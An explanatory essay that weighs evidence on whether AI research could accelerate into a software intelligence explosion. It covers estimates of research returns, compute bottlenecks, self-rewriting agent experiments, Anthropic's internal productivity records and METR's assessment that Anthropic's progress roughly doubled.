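Measuring r is not enough to predict a singularity, because a measurement describes AI as it is now and a singularity depends on what happens at every later stage. Suppose some measure of AI grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second and 30% in the third. This could be the start of a singularity, but it also fits a growth rate that keeps rising by ten percentage points a month. In that case, the measure would be about 310 times its original value after a year and would never become infinite.

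Thorstad raised the same problem with Chalmers's example of Turing. The problem applies equally to sceptics' arguments, because r could be below 1 today and rise later, for example if someone discovers a new kind of algorithm with many easy improvements. Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about how returns will change, measuring them over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion. He still counts an r above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests also tracking how r changes and how short the rounds can get.

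The choice of scale is less of a problem here than it was for Chalmers. People can still disagree about whether progress is exponential, as they can with chess ratings. But if a quantity becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm does too, so switching between the two scales doesn't change whether there is a singularity.

A rough measurement is also least useful when r is close to 1. In the table, ten doublings take 25 years if r is 0.8 and about six years if r is 1.2. But in practice the next ten doublings matter much more than whether growth would eventually become infinite, and a measurement of r is more informative about them.

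The starting speed can matter as much as r. A constant tenfold speed-up produces a decade of progress in a year without any explosion, and progress can be nearly as fast even while it is slowing down. If r is 0.8 and the first doubling takes a tenth of a year, ten doublings take about two and a half years and make AI a thousand times as efficient, even though each doubling takes longer than the last, as Naam expected.

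### Cheaper AI and more capable AI

The standard equation assumes that enough copies of a weak researcher can replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, thinks this is implausible for AI research. The assumption implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

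In Tadepalli's model, research consists of many tasks, all of which contribute to the result. AI can do some of them, and people have to do the rest. The numbers of human researchers and chips are fixed. AI can improve by becoming more capable, so that it can do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, so that it does more work per chip on the tasks it can already do. Doing better work with the same number of chips also counts as efficiency.

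Consider a simplified case with 100 human researchers, in which every task is essential and nobody can make up for a shortage of one by doing more of another. The table shows how many human researchers it would take to do the same amount of research without AI:

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour worth 300 people | AI labour worth 3,000 people | AI labour worth 30,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
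| 50% | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 90% | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% | 400 | 3,100 | 10,000 |

In the top row, making AI a hundred times as efficient doesn't increase research, because 100 people still have to do half of the tasks. In the first column, raising the share of tasks AI can do from 90% to 99% doesn't increase it either. There are already too few chips for AI to do all the tasks it can, so people do some of them, and the total can't exceed the 400 workers available. Research grows enormously only if AI becomes more efficient and can also do more of the tasks.

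Tadepalli finds that an explosion can sustain itself only if two things happen each time cumulative research doubles. AI's efficiency must more than double, and so must the limit set by the remaining human tasks. In the simplified case, the second condition means that the share of tasks only people can do must fall by more than half. A smaller fall is enough if researchers can partly make up for a missing task by doing more of others.

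Progress eventually depends on the slower of two improvements, making AI cheaper and having it take over new tasks, because neither can replace the other. If AI becomes cheaper without taking over new tasks, people become the bottleneck. If it takes over new tasks without becoming cheaper, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work. Naam's example of Intel fits the first case, because its chips became vastly faster but its engineers still had to do much of the design work.

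In the model, an explosion can also happen despite the bottlenecks Thorstad describes. AI doesn't have to take over every research task, but it has to keep taking over more of them. Thorstad points out that if you speed up nine-tenths of a process but not the rest, the whole process can become at most ten times as fast. That limit applies only while the slow part stays at a tenth. If the slow part shrinks to a twentieth, the limit rises to twenty times, and if it keeps shrinking fast enough, the limit never stops progress.

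Tadepalli assumes that the relationship between research and each kind of improvement stays the same at every level of technology. The last few tasks could instead be much harder to automate, especially if they require judgment that nobody knows how to train. The model also counts only the chips that run AI researchers, and leaves out those needed to train new models and run experiments, so a company could meet both conditions and still have too few chips for the work of a million AI researchers.

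## Measured returns to AI research

Naam guessed that his difficulty exponent k is 2 or more, which would make r, the returns to research, at most 0.5. Several groups have since estimated r from the history of technologies and found that it varies greatly between fields.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared progress in many fields with the number of people working on it. Progress per researcher fell in almost every field. The eighteenfold fall for computer chips that Thorstad cites comes from this paper. Across the whole US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

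These declines don't determine r, which is still about 5 for chips because their density doubled so often, making k about 0.2. For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues' figures imply that r is about a third and k about 3. Naam's guess would therefore be about right for the economy and wrong by a factor of ten for chips. Knowing which of the two AI resembles would require measuring r for AI research.

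### Chess programs, image recognition and language models

Estimating r requires records of both progress and the research behind it. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, found their best data in computer chess, where ratings track the strength of the free program Stockfish over a long period. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, extended the method to language models. They measured progress by how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance fell, and research by the number of papers published. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, based their estimate on computer vision, the study of how to make machines recognise images.

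| Estimate | Output | Research input | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | Playing strength of Stockfish | Development work on Stockfish | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | Efficiency at recognising images | Research on computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | Efficiency at recognising images | Papers on vision and deep learning | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
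| Ho and Whitfill, language | Efficiency of language models | Papers on language processing and deep learning | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Estimates vary even more for other kinds of software. Erdil and colleagues put r between 1.3 and 6.9 for programs that solve logic puzzles such as 3-SAT, and between 0.2 and 3.1 for linear programming, the mathematics of sharing out limited resources. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, draws on the same survey and sets r at 1.25. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, give a range of 1 to 4.

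The chess estimate is the lowest in the table and has the best data behind it, but Erdil and colleagues can't rule out that progress attracted developers rather than the other way around. They also tried a simpler method for chess, dividing the average growth of output by the average growth of research, and found that it probably overestimates r by a lot. Researchers have only average growth rates for vision and language models, so those estimates could also be too high.

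Counting papers can also leave out relevant researchers. Language models use "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision, but a count of language papers leaves out the people who developed them. Counting only the staff of AI companies leaves out universities. Suppose a company doubles its research staff in a year, while half of the ideas it used at the start came from universities that haven't grown. The research behind its progress has then grown by only 50%, so a smaller increase in effort produced the same gain. Ho and Whitfill think the true r may be higher than their estimates because of this kind of mistake.

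Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the work on software and found it inconclusive, but still recommended preparing for returns high enough to make growth accelerate. That is reasonable, since four of the seven ranges above include values on both sides of 1.

### Tadepalli's two returns

In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires AI to become cheaper to run and also to take over more research tasks. Each kind of progress has its own r, and both values have to be above 1.

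Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency grows at a continuous rate of 0.92 a year and staff at leading AI companies at 0.86. Efficiency therefore multiplies by e^0.92, or about 2.5, every year, and staff by about 2.4. That is 1.33 doublings of efficiency for every 1.24 doublings of staff. The ratio of these, r, is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

The share of research tasks that AI can do is harder to measure, because nobody has published a full list of tasks showing which ones AI can do. Tadepalli estimates it from METR's time horizons:

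1. In METR's collection of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon brings about 60% of the remaining human-only work within AI's reach.
2. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, but only about 46% of that growth came from better software. The rest came from training with more computing power, which an explosion on a fixed number of chips wouldn't have.
3. Each doubling of research therefore cuts the human-only share by a factor of about 2.5. If people had to do 10% of the tasks before, they have to do 4% afterwards.
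4. That raises the limit set by human work about elevenfold, or 3.45 doublings.

The capability return is therefore 3.45, with a 95% range of 0.60 to 8.22. The central estimate is well above 1, but the 60% in the first step comes from only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours. If the calculation includes tasks of one to four hours, each doubling of the horizon covers only about 30% of the remaining work. METR's tasks also have clear goals and automatic scoring, unlike the work of choosing a research direction.

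To see how much these uncertainties matter, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations, each with random values for six inputs. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of them. In another 37%, AI took over tasks quickly enough but didn't become efficient quickly enough. The opposite happened in 7%, and both conditions failed in the remaining 7%.

The 49% figure is the share of simulations that met both conditions, and it depends on the ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the published evidence. Tadepalli warns against reading it as the probability of an explosion. The model also leaves out the need for computing power to run experiments, which could make an explosion less likely, and any separate boost from AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make one more likely.

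The simulations are more useful for showing what to measure next. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while learning all five other inputs would remove 24%. None of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, but 85% of the fastest fifth did.

### How fast AI is becoming more efficient

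Estimates of that rate differ by more than a factor of ten. Tadepalli's 0.92 is a weighted average of the first four rates below. The last comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. In every row, r is the growth rate divided by 0.86, the growth of research staff:

| What becomes more efficient | Gain in a year | Growth rate | r |
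|---|---|---|---|
| Training, counting only gains that don't depend on scale | 1.1 times | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Recognising images | 2.5 times | 0.92 | 1.07 |
| Training language models | 2.7 times | 0.99 | 1.15 |
| Running models that answer science questions | 3.2 times | 1.17 | 1.36 |
| Training to a given level on a combined scale of benchmarks | 6 times | 1.79 | 2.08 |

With the same growth in staff, r is 1.07 at Tadepalli's baseline and 2.08 if efficiency improves sixfold a year. In the simple model, if the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take about eight years with r at 1.07 and a little over three with r at 2.08.

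The two rates differ partly because they measure different things. Half of Tadepalli's average comes from the cost of running a model at a fixed score, which determines how many AI researchers can run on a given number of chips. The sixfold figure measures the cost of training a model to a given level on a general scale, and a model can become cheaper to train without becoming cheaper to run. That scale also includes new abilities, which Tadepalli already counts under capability, so using the sixfold figure for efficiency would count some progress twice.

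Comparisons of the computing power used to train models can also exaggerate progress if the earlier model was trained wastefully. If one company uses ten times as much computing power as it needed, the next company to match its model without that waste will seem to have made training ten times more efficient. For these reasons, 2.08 is better treated as a high estimate than as a correction to 1.07.

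The lowest rate comes from experiments by Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), who retrained older AI designs with and without later innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but a factor of 2,700 came from changes whose benefit depends on the size of the training run. The remaining changes produced a gain of only about 2.6-fold over eleven years. An important example of a change that depends on size is the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how its advantage over the older networks it replaced grows as training runs get larger.

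A software intelligence explosion happens on a fixed number of chips, so if past innovations paid off mainly because training runs kept growing, the gains might stop once the runs stopped growing. With r at 0.10, k would be about 10, and Naam would have been far too optimistic.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts the point but expects the effect to be small. In his hypothetical example, a new design improves efficiency by 10% in a small training run and fourfold in a run 100,000 times as large. A company that already trains at the larger size gets the fourfold gain without buying more chips. Davidson thinks that AI companies measure progress every few months, too short a time for training runs to grow much, so most of the gain they see must come from new algorithms. He would like the companies to publish data that could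 confirm this. Until they do, 0.09 is probably far too low for a leading company, but the higher rates may be somewhat inflated.

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Tadepalli uses a growth rate of 0.86 a year because the number of staff at the leading companies has more than doubled every year since ChatGPT came out. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector grew by only about 23% a year, and dividing 0.92 by that growth gives an r of 4.4. If research effort also includes the computing power used for experiments, it grows at about 1.15 a year, and r falls to 0.80. These choices about what to count change r more than most of the statistical errors do.

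Companies' internal figures could help measure the returns to AI research, and Anthropic released some in December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of AI's capabilities in recent years. He added that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated.

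If outsiders overestimated the computing power, they probably underestimated how much algorithms improved. Suppose a new model performs as well as the old algorithms would have with 16 times as much computing power. If the developer used four times as much, better algorithms account for the remaining factor of four, but if it used only twice as much, they account for a factor of eight. With staff growth of 0.86, going from a factor of four to a factor of eight raises r from 1.6 to 2.4.

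But Kaplan also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Better algorithms may be the main reason models improve, but finding them takes many experiments, which need chips. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, attributes both points to Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder. He expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs don't grow much, but he still regards computing power as essential.

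### Can more researchers replace more experiments?

A million AI researchers would have plenty of ideas but would face long waits for the computers needed to test them. Whether they could still make rapid progress depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

Ho and Whitfill estimate r for OpenAI by counting both staff and computing power as research inputs. From late 2022, OpenAI's staff grew at a rate of 0.85 a year and its spending on computing power at about 1.3. They give computing power about two thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, which puts the growth of total research effort at about 1.15. Algorithms improved at 1.1, so r, the ratio of algorithmic improvement to growth in research effort, is about 0.96.

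In an explosion on a fixed number of chips, only the labour part of this effort would grow. A standard economic formula gives labour the remaining third of the weight, so Ho and Whitfill divide every estimate of r by three. The estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to 0.63, and the one for OpenAI falls from 0.96 to 0.32. None of their estimates would then support an explosion.

The formula assumes labour can replace computing power to a moderate extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested this in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?* by estimating the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. An elasticity of 2 means if computing power becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers, companies use 2% more of it per researcher. At 0, they need the two in fixed proportions, like drivers and taxis. An explosion with a fixed supply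 of chips is much easier to sustain if the elasticity is above 1.

Tadepalli reports that Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and research labor in two ways. When they counted all research computing power, they got 2.58, which would make the two good substitutes. When they counted only experiments as large as the leading models, they got −0.10. A negative elasticity makes no economic sense here, but the margin of error includes 0, so the result effectively means the two are needed in fixed proportions.

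The results can be opposite depending on whether computing power is measured in total or by the number of full-sized experiments it can run. The two measures differ because the leading models grew along with the companies' computing power. Suppose a company has 100 researchers and enough chips for ten full-sized experiments a year. A few years later it has 100 times as much computing power, but a full-sized experiment also needs 100 times as much. Each researcher has far more computing power to work with, but the company can still run only ten full-sized experiments a year.

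The right measure depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If ideas that work in a small model usually work in a large one, AI researchers could test thousands of ideas with little compute and do full-sized runs only for the best ones. But some of the most valuable innovations have little benefit at small scale, as in Davidson's example, and researchers relying on small experiments would discard them.

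The essay *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates the effect of a fairly strong bottleneck. Under a formula economists often use, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about thirtyfold if the chips stayed the same. That limit rules out endless acceleration but still allows about thirty years of progress in one year.

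Better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need, which weakens the case for cutting r by a factor of three. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Both inputs then grow as AI improves, and the full r applies. This works for experiments on models of a fixed ability, but less well if each experiment has to use as much computing power as the latest leading model. The right correction is therefore probably between none and a factor of three, but nobody has measured it. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

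There is some evidence that research computing power matters at the leading companies. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company with faster researchers would also buy more computing power for them, and that accounting for this extra computing power reduces AI's share to less than half. The post uses a formula in which ten times as much research labour, with no extra computing power, makes progress only about 3.5 times as fast.

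In practice, the number of chips isn't fixed. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. Some of this money pays for serving customers, but while the growth in spending lasts, research can speed up even if software alone couldn't sustain an explosion. The companies' recent progress is therefore a poor guide to what they could do without more chips.

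### What remains of Naam's guess

Since k is 1 divided by r, each estimate can be compared directly with Naam's. The last column shows how long ten doublings of efficiency would take if AI did the research, the first doubling took a year, and experiments weren't a bottleneck:

| Estimate | k | Range of k | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naam's lowest guess | 2 | – | 1,023 years |
| Erdil and colleagues, chess | 1.20 | 0.9–1.9 | 21 years |
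| Tadepalli, efficiency | 0.93 | 0.4–2.2 | 8.2 years |
| Davidson and Houlden, vision | 0.83 | 0.3–2.5 | 6.3 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, vision | 0.79 | 0.5–1.4 | 5.7 years |
| Ho and Whitfill, language | 0.53 | 0.3–0.9 | 3.5 years |

A k of 2 or more looks too pessimistic. Every central estimate is well below 2, and three of the five ranges exclude it. All five ranges exclude Naam's other suggestion, that difficulty might grow as the cube of intelligence.

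Naam's conclusion could still be right for a reason he didn't give. If a shortage of experiments cuts r by a factor of three, k triples, and its central estimates range from 1.6 to 3.6. Self-improvement on a fixed number of chips would then slow down about as much as he expected, even though better algorithms aren't especially hard to find.

Without that correction, the data are not enough to tell whether the exponent is above or below 1. The estimate for chess is slightly above 1 and the others are below it, but only the range for language models excludes 1, and that estimate depends on counting papers. In 2014 Naam could treat a k of about 1 as an unlikely special case, but it is now close to the middle of the published estimates.

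If an explosion did happen, it would probably be fast by the standards of ordinary research. Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that it would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. This pace is faster than the table suggests, because a large number of AI researchers could complete the first doubling in much less than a year, but it is still much slower than a takeoff in days or weeks.

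## Experiments and records of AI doing AI research

The estimates of r come mostly from years when people did nearly all AI research. AI now does a growing share of the research, so researchers can test how well it does the work, and outsiders can check whether the companies that use AI most are progressing faster.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. The rewritten code has to pass the same correctness checks as the original. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the original code 4 times as fast.

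Anthropic warns against treating the figure of 52 as a real-world speed-up, because it depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is. The code that trains a company's best models is presumably much less wasteful. The comparison between models is more useful, since they all took the same test. It shows that AI has become superhuman at this kind of work, where somebody else sets the goal and a timer shows within minutes whether an idea worked.

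In a less restricted test, AI agents worked on whether a weak AI model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Researchers study this by training the strong model on the weak model's answers, mistakes included. Suppose the weak model gets 60% of questions right, and the strong model would get 80% if it trained on correct answers. The aim is to close as much of that gap as possible without using the correct answers.

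Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap, which in this example would bring the strong model to about 65%. A team of Claude agents closed 97%, which would bring the model to just over 79%. The agents came up with their own hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with each other.

This is impressive, but the agents worked for a total of 800 hours, while two people working a normal week would put in about 80. On the other hand, agents can work in parallel, and the computing for the whole project cost about $18,000, or roughly $22 per agent-hour, which is less than most AI researchers earn.

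People still chose the problem and decided how to score the answers. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. That is a serious limitation if AI is to speed up its own development, because a company needs discoveries that work on its largest models.

### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also tested whether its models could make the small, everyday decisions of a researcher. It collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It gave each model only the work up to that point and asked for a next step. Another copy of Claude, which had access to how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's idea or the researcher's was better. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

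The test favours the models, because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly. On another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If a researcher chose badly at one decision in ten, a model with these scores would make the better suggestion at about 24% of all decisions (0.1 × 64% + 0.9 × 20%), so putting it in charge would make the research worse.

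The improvement from 51% to 64% in five months still suggests that judgment can improve along with other abilities. Anthropic also argues that great insights matter less than people think. Ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart, and most progress in between comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, AI could speed up research a lot while people still choose the direction.

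### An agent that rewrites itself

None of these tests shows whether an AI that improves itself also gets better at improving itself, which an intelligence explosion would require. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent of the same name that researchers at the University of British Columbia and the Tokyo company Sakana AI built to test this.

The agent is a language model plus ordinary software, such as tools for reading and editing files. It rewrites that software, and the experimenters test each new version on programming problems. They keep earlier versions as well as the best one, since a mediocre version may lead to a good one later. After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of the problems on SWE-bench, a test made from real bugs in public software, up from 20% at the start.

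In a control run, only the original agent made changes, never the improved versions, and the gains were smaller. This is direct evidence that the improved versions were also better at making changes, at least for a while.

But the language model stayed the same throughout, so all the gains had to come from better tools and instructions, which eventually run out. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* predicts that quick rounds of this kind will exhaust their improvements early. The experiment also used programming skill as a proxy for skill at self-improvement, which is reasonable for an agent made of code but less so for the whole process of training a new model.

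### Developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers, who worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for, and those tasks took them 19% longer. The programmers had expected AI to save them time, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by about 20%.

The models in that trial are now very old, so we can infer almost nothing about today's AI from the slowdown. The gap between people's impressions and their recorded times still matters, because much of the later evidence comes from asking people how much AI helps them.

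METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools, but METR (2026) reported in February that many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, and that this affected which tasks they chose to include. One said that working the old way felt like walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Suppose AI saves a programmer most of the time on five out of ten tasks and none on the rest. If the programmer leaves out the first five for fear of having to do them by hand, the trial will find that AI makes no difference. METR did estimate a speed-up this time, but the margin of error included no effect. It suggested shorter, more intensive experiments, in which participants would be more willing to follow the rules.

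Surveys avoid that problem, but they again depend on people judging accurately how much AI helps them. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondents said that AI made them 3 times as fast and made their work between 1.4 and 2 times as valuable. The speed figure is higher partly because people spend some of the time they save on things that weren't worth doing before. The same people thought that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around the time the trial found that AI slowed programmers down. They may have been right, since they did different work from the programmers in the trial, but the mismatch is a reason to treat their other answers with some caution.

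### Anthropic's own records

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its main codebase. The figure had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of Claude Code. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024.

Anthropic says 8 times is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Lines of code measure quantity, not quality, and an AI that uses 200 lines where a person would have used 50 raises the count fourfold without doing anything more. Staff disagree about the quality of Claude's code, but many think it was worse than people's in late 2025 and about as good by the following spring.

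Even so, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure implies researchers at Anthropic are getting more than twice as much done, as long as the new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones. For example, suppose coding has a weight of one third in research and everything else has a weight of two thirds, in the kind of formula economists use for combining inputs. Eight times as much code then multiplies research by the cube root of 8, which is 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion.

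Anthropic also polled 130 of its research employees in March 2026. The median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the real figure was somewhat lower, because many people may not have thought carefully about the question and because METR's research shows that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for providing little evidence, because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

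Some of the extra output is also work that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one type of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. But Anthropic would never have given someone four years to do it, so the company gained a more reliable system, which presumably helps its researchers a little, rather than four years of research.

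If each engineer merges 8 times as much code with Claude writing it, each also has 8 times as much to review, and Anthropic says that human review has become a bottleneck. Part of the solution is another AI that checks every proposed change. When Anthropic tried this AI reviewer on old code, the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

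Measuring AI progress is the best way to find out whether all this activity speeds it up. METR tried to do this in its assessment of 5 November 2026, which is the most direct evidence so far.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises work done at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October by a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people. The team looked at internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said they wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was nearer to 1.3 or 3 times.

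The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so a model can be compared with a much weaker one even if no single test suits both. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress in the past year as in the two years before it.

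Other ways of doing the calculation give different answers:

| Data or method | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Lowest and highest of the alternative analyses | 1.1 and 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| Anthropic's earlier estimate, without its newest internal models | 1.7 times |

The last row comes from *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone could be read as showing one big jump, at Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The unreleased models' scores kept rising quickly after the jump, which makes that explanation much harder to believe.

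Anthropic's figures from the spring show why one jump in scores isn't enough to establish a faster trend. If the trend bends at Claude Opus 4.5, the company's rate of improvement rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, or 1.86 times as fast. If it bends at the next model, Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, more than 4 times as fast. The second estimate depends almost entirely on a single model released two months later. METR had a full year of data, so its estimate is much less sensitive to any one release.

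The pace of progress for all developers together has risen less, only 1.4-fold. METR gives two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic may have understated its earlier progress, making its recent progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned for benchmarks than other companies' models. Other companies may also simply have accelerated less.

A deeper problem with any figure like 1.9 is that, as with chess ratings, nobody knows whether a point near the top of the scale is as big a step as one lower down. Models are also nearing the maximum score on many of Anthropic's benchmarks, which makes the newest models harder to rank. The finding applies only to tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Anthropic might be getting no faster at improving its models' performance on messier work, such as choosing a research direction.

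### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old pace without AI's help. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It confidently rules out one explanation, that Anthropic's training compute started growing faster.

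That doesn't rule out computing power altogether, because experiments, like training runs, need chips. Tadepalli argues that extra chips for experiments reduce AI's share to less than half. METR's 80% could still be right if the company's researchers got much faster and the number of experiments didn't grow more than usual, but outsiders can't check this.

METR reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" suggesting it might soon. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

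Readers have to take much of this on trust. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything that wasn't already public, and the company removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to keep competitors from learning confidential details that would speed them up. This is plausible, since a list of the methods that worked best would be very valuable to a competitor. But the redactions also make the public case for a doubling weaker than the case METR saw.

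There are some reasons to worry about METR's independence. It took no payment, but it used free access to Anthropic's models, and it acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague with no such conflict reviewed that person's work. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

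In August, Anthropic said in a public report that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the company was less sure and called a factor of 2 plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97, and said that the public report understated what was happening. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

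The result also seems to have surprised experts. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, who studies AI's effect on research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Wishful thinking is a less likely explanation when people find more acceleration than they expected.

Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has very probably accelerated, and AI is probably an important cause. The factor of 2 is much less certain, and the 80% figure is an informed guess.

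### How much faster the researchers must be

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains why AI must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two if it has doubled the pace of progress. She works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

Models improve through bigger training runs and better algorithms, and researchers mainly affect the algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one doubling of effective compute a year. For models to improve twice as fast overall, with training runs growing no faster than before, algorithms would have to contribute three of the four doublings a year, so they would have to improve 3 times as fast. If algorithms had contributed two doublings a year and training runs one, the total would have to rise from three to six. Algorithms would then have to contribute five, which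 means improving 2.5 times as fast.

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes, for simplicity, that the two matter about equally, so progress on algorithms grows with the square root of research labour. Improving algorithms 3 times as fast then takes 9 times as much labour. Allowing for uncertainty, she estimates 4 to 9 times as much.

Her final estimate is about 10 times, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas. Each researcher would do ten days of work every day. She notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. Their reports aren't strong support, because people in one trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

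The estimate also depends on how many experiments researchers can run. If Anthropic gave its researchers 3 times as many chips for experiments as it otherwise would have, 3 times as much labour would be enough, since the square root of 3 × 3 is 3. Either the tenfold speed-up or Tadepalli's smaller one could therefore produce the same test scores.

### One doubling or the first of many

A doubled pace is what the beginning of an intelligence explosion would look like. It is also what a single useful invention would look like. Here are three possible futures in which one year of research after October 2025 delivers two years of progress at the old rate:

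| Year from October | One step up | Still accelerating | Fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 2 years of progress | 2 | 2 |
| 2026 | 2 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 2027 | 2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Total after three years | 6 | 14 | 4.7 |

The first rows are identical, so one year's average isn't enough to distinguish these futures. The average also doesn't show changes in pace during the year. A pace of 1.5 in the first half and 2.3 in the second averages 1.9, the same as a steady pace of 1.9, and METR's margin of error is too wide to distinguish the two.

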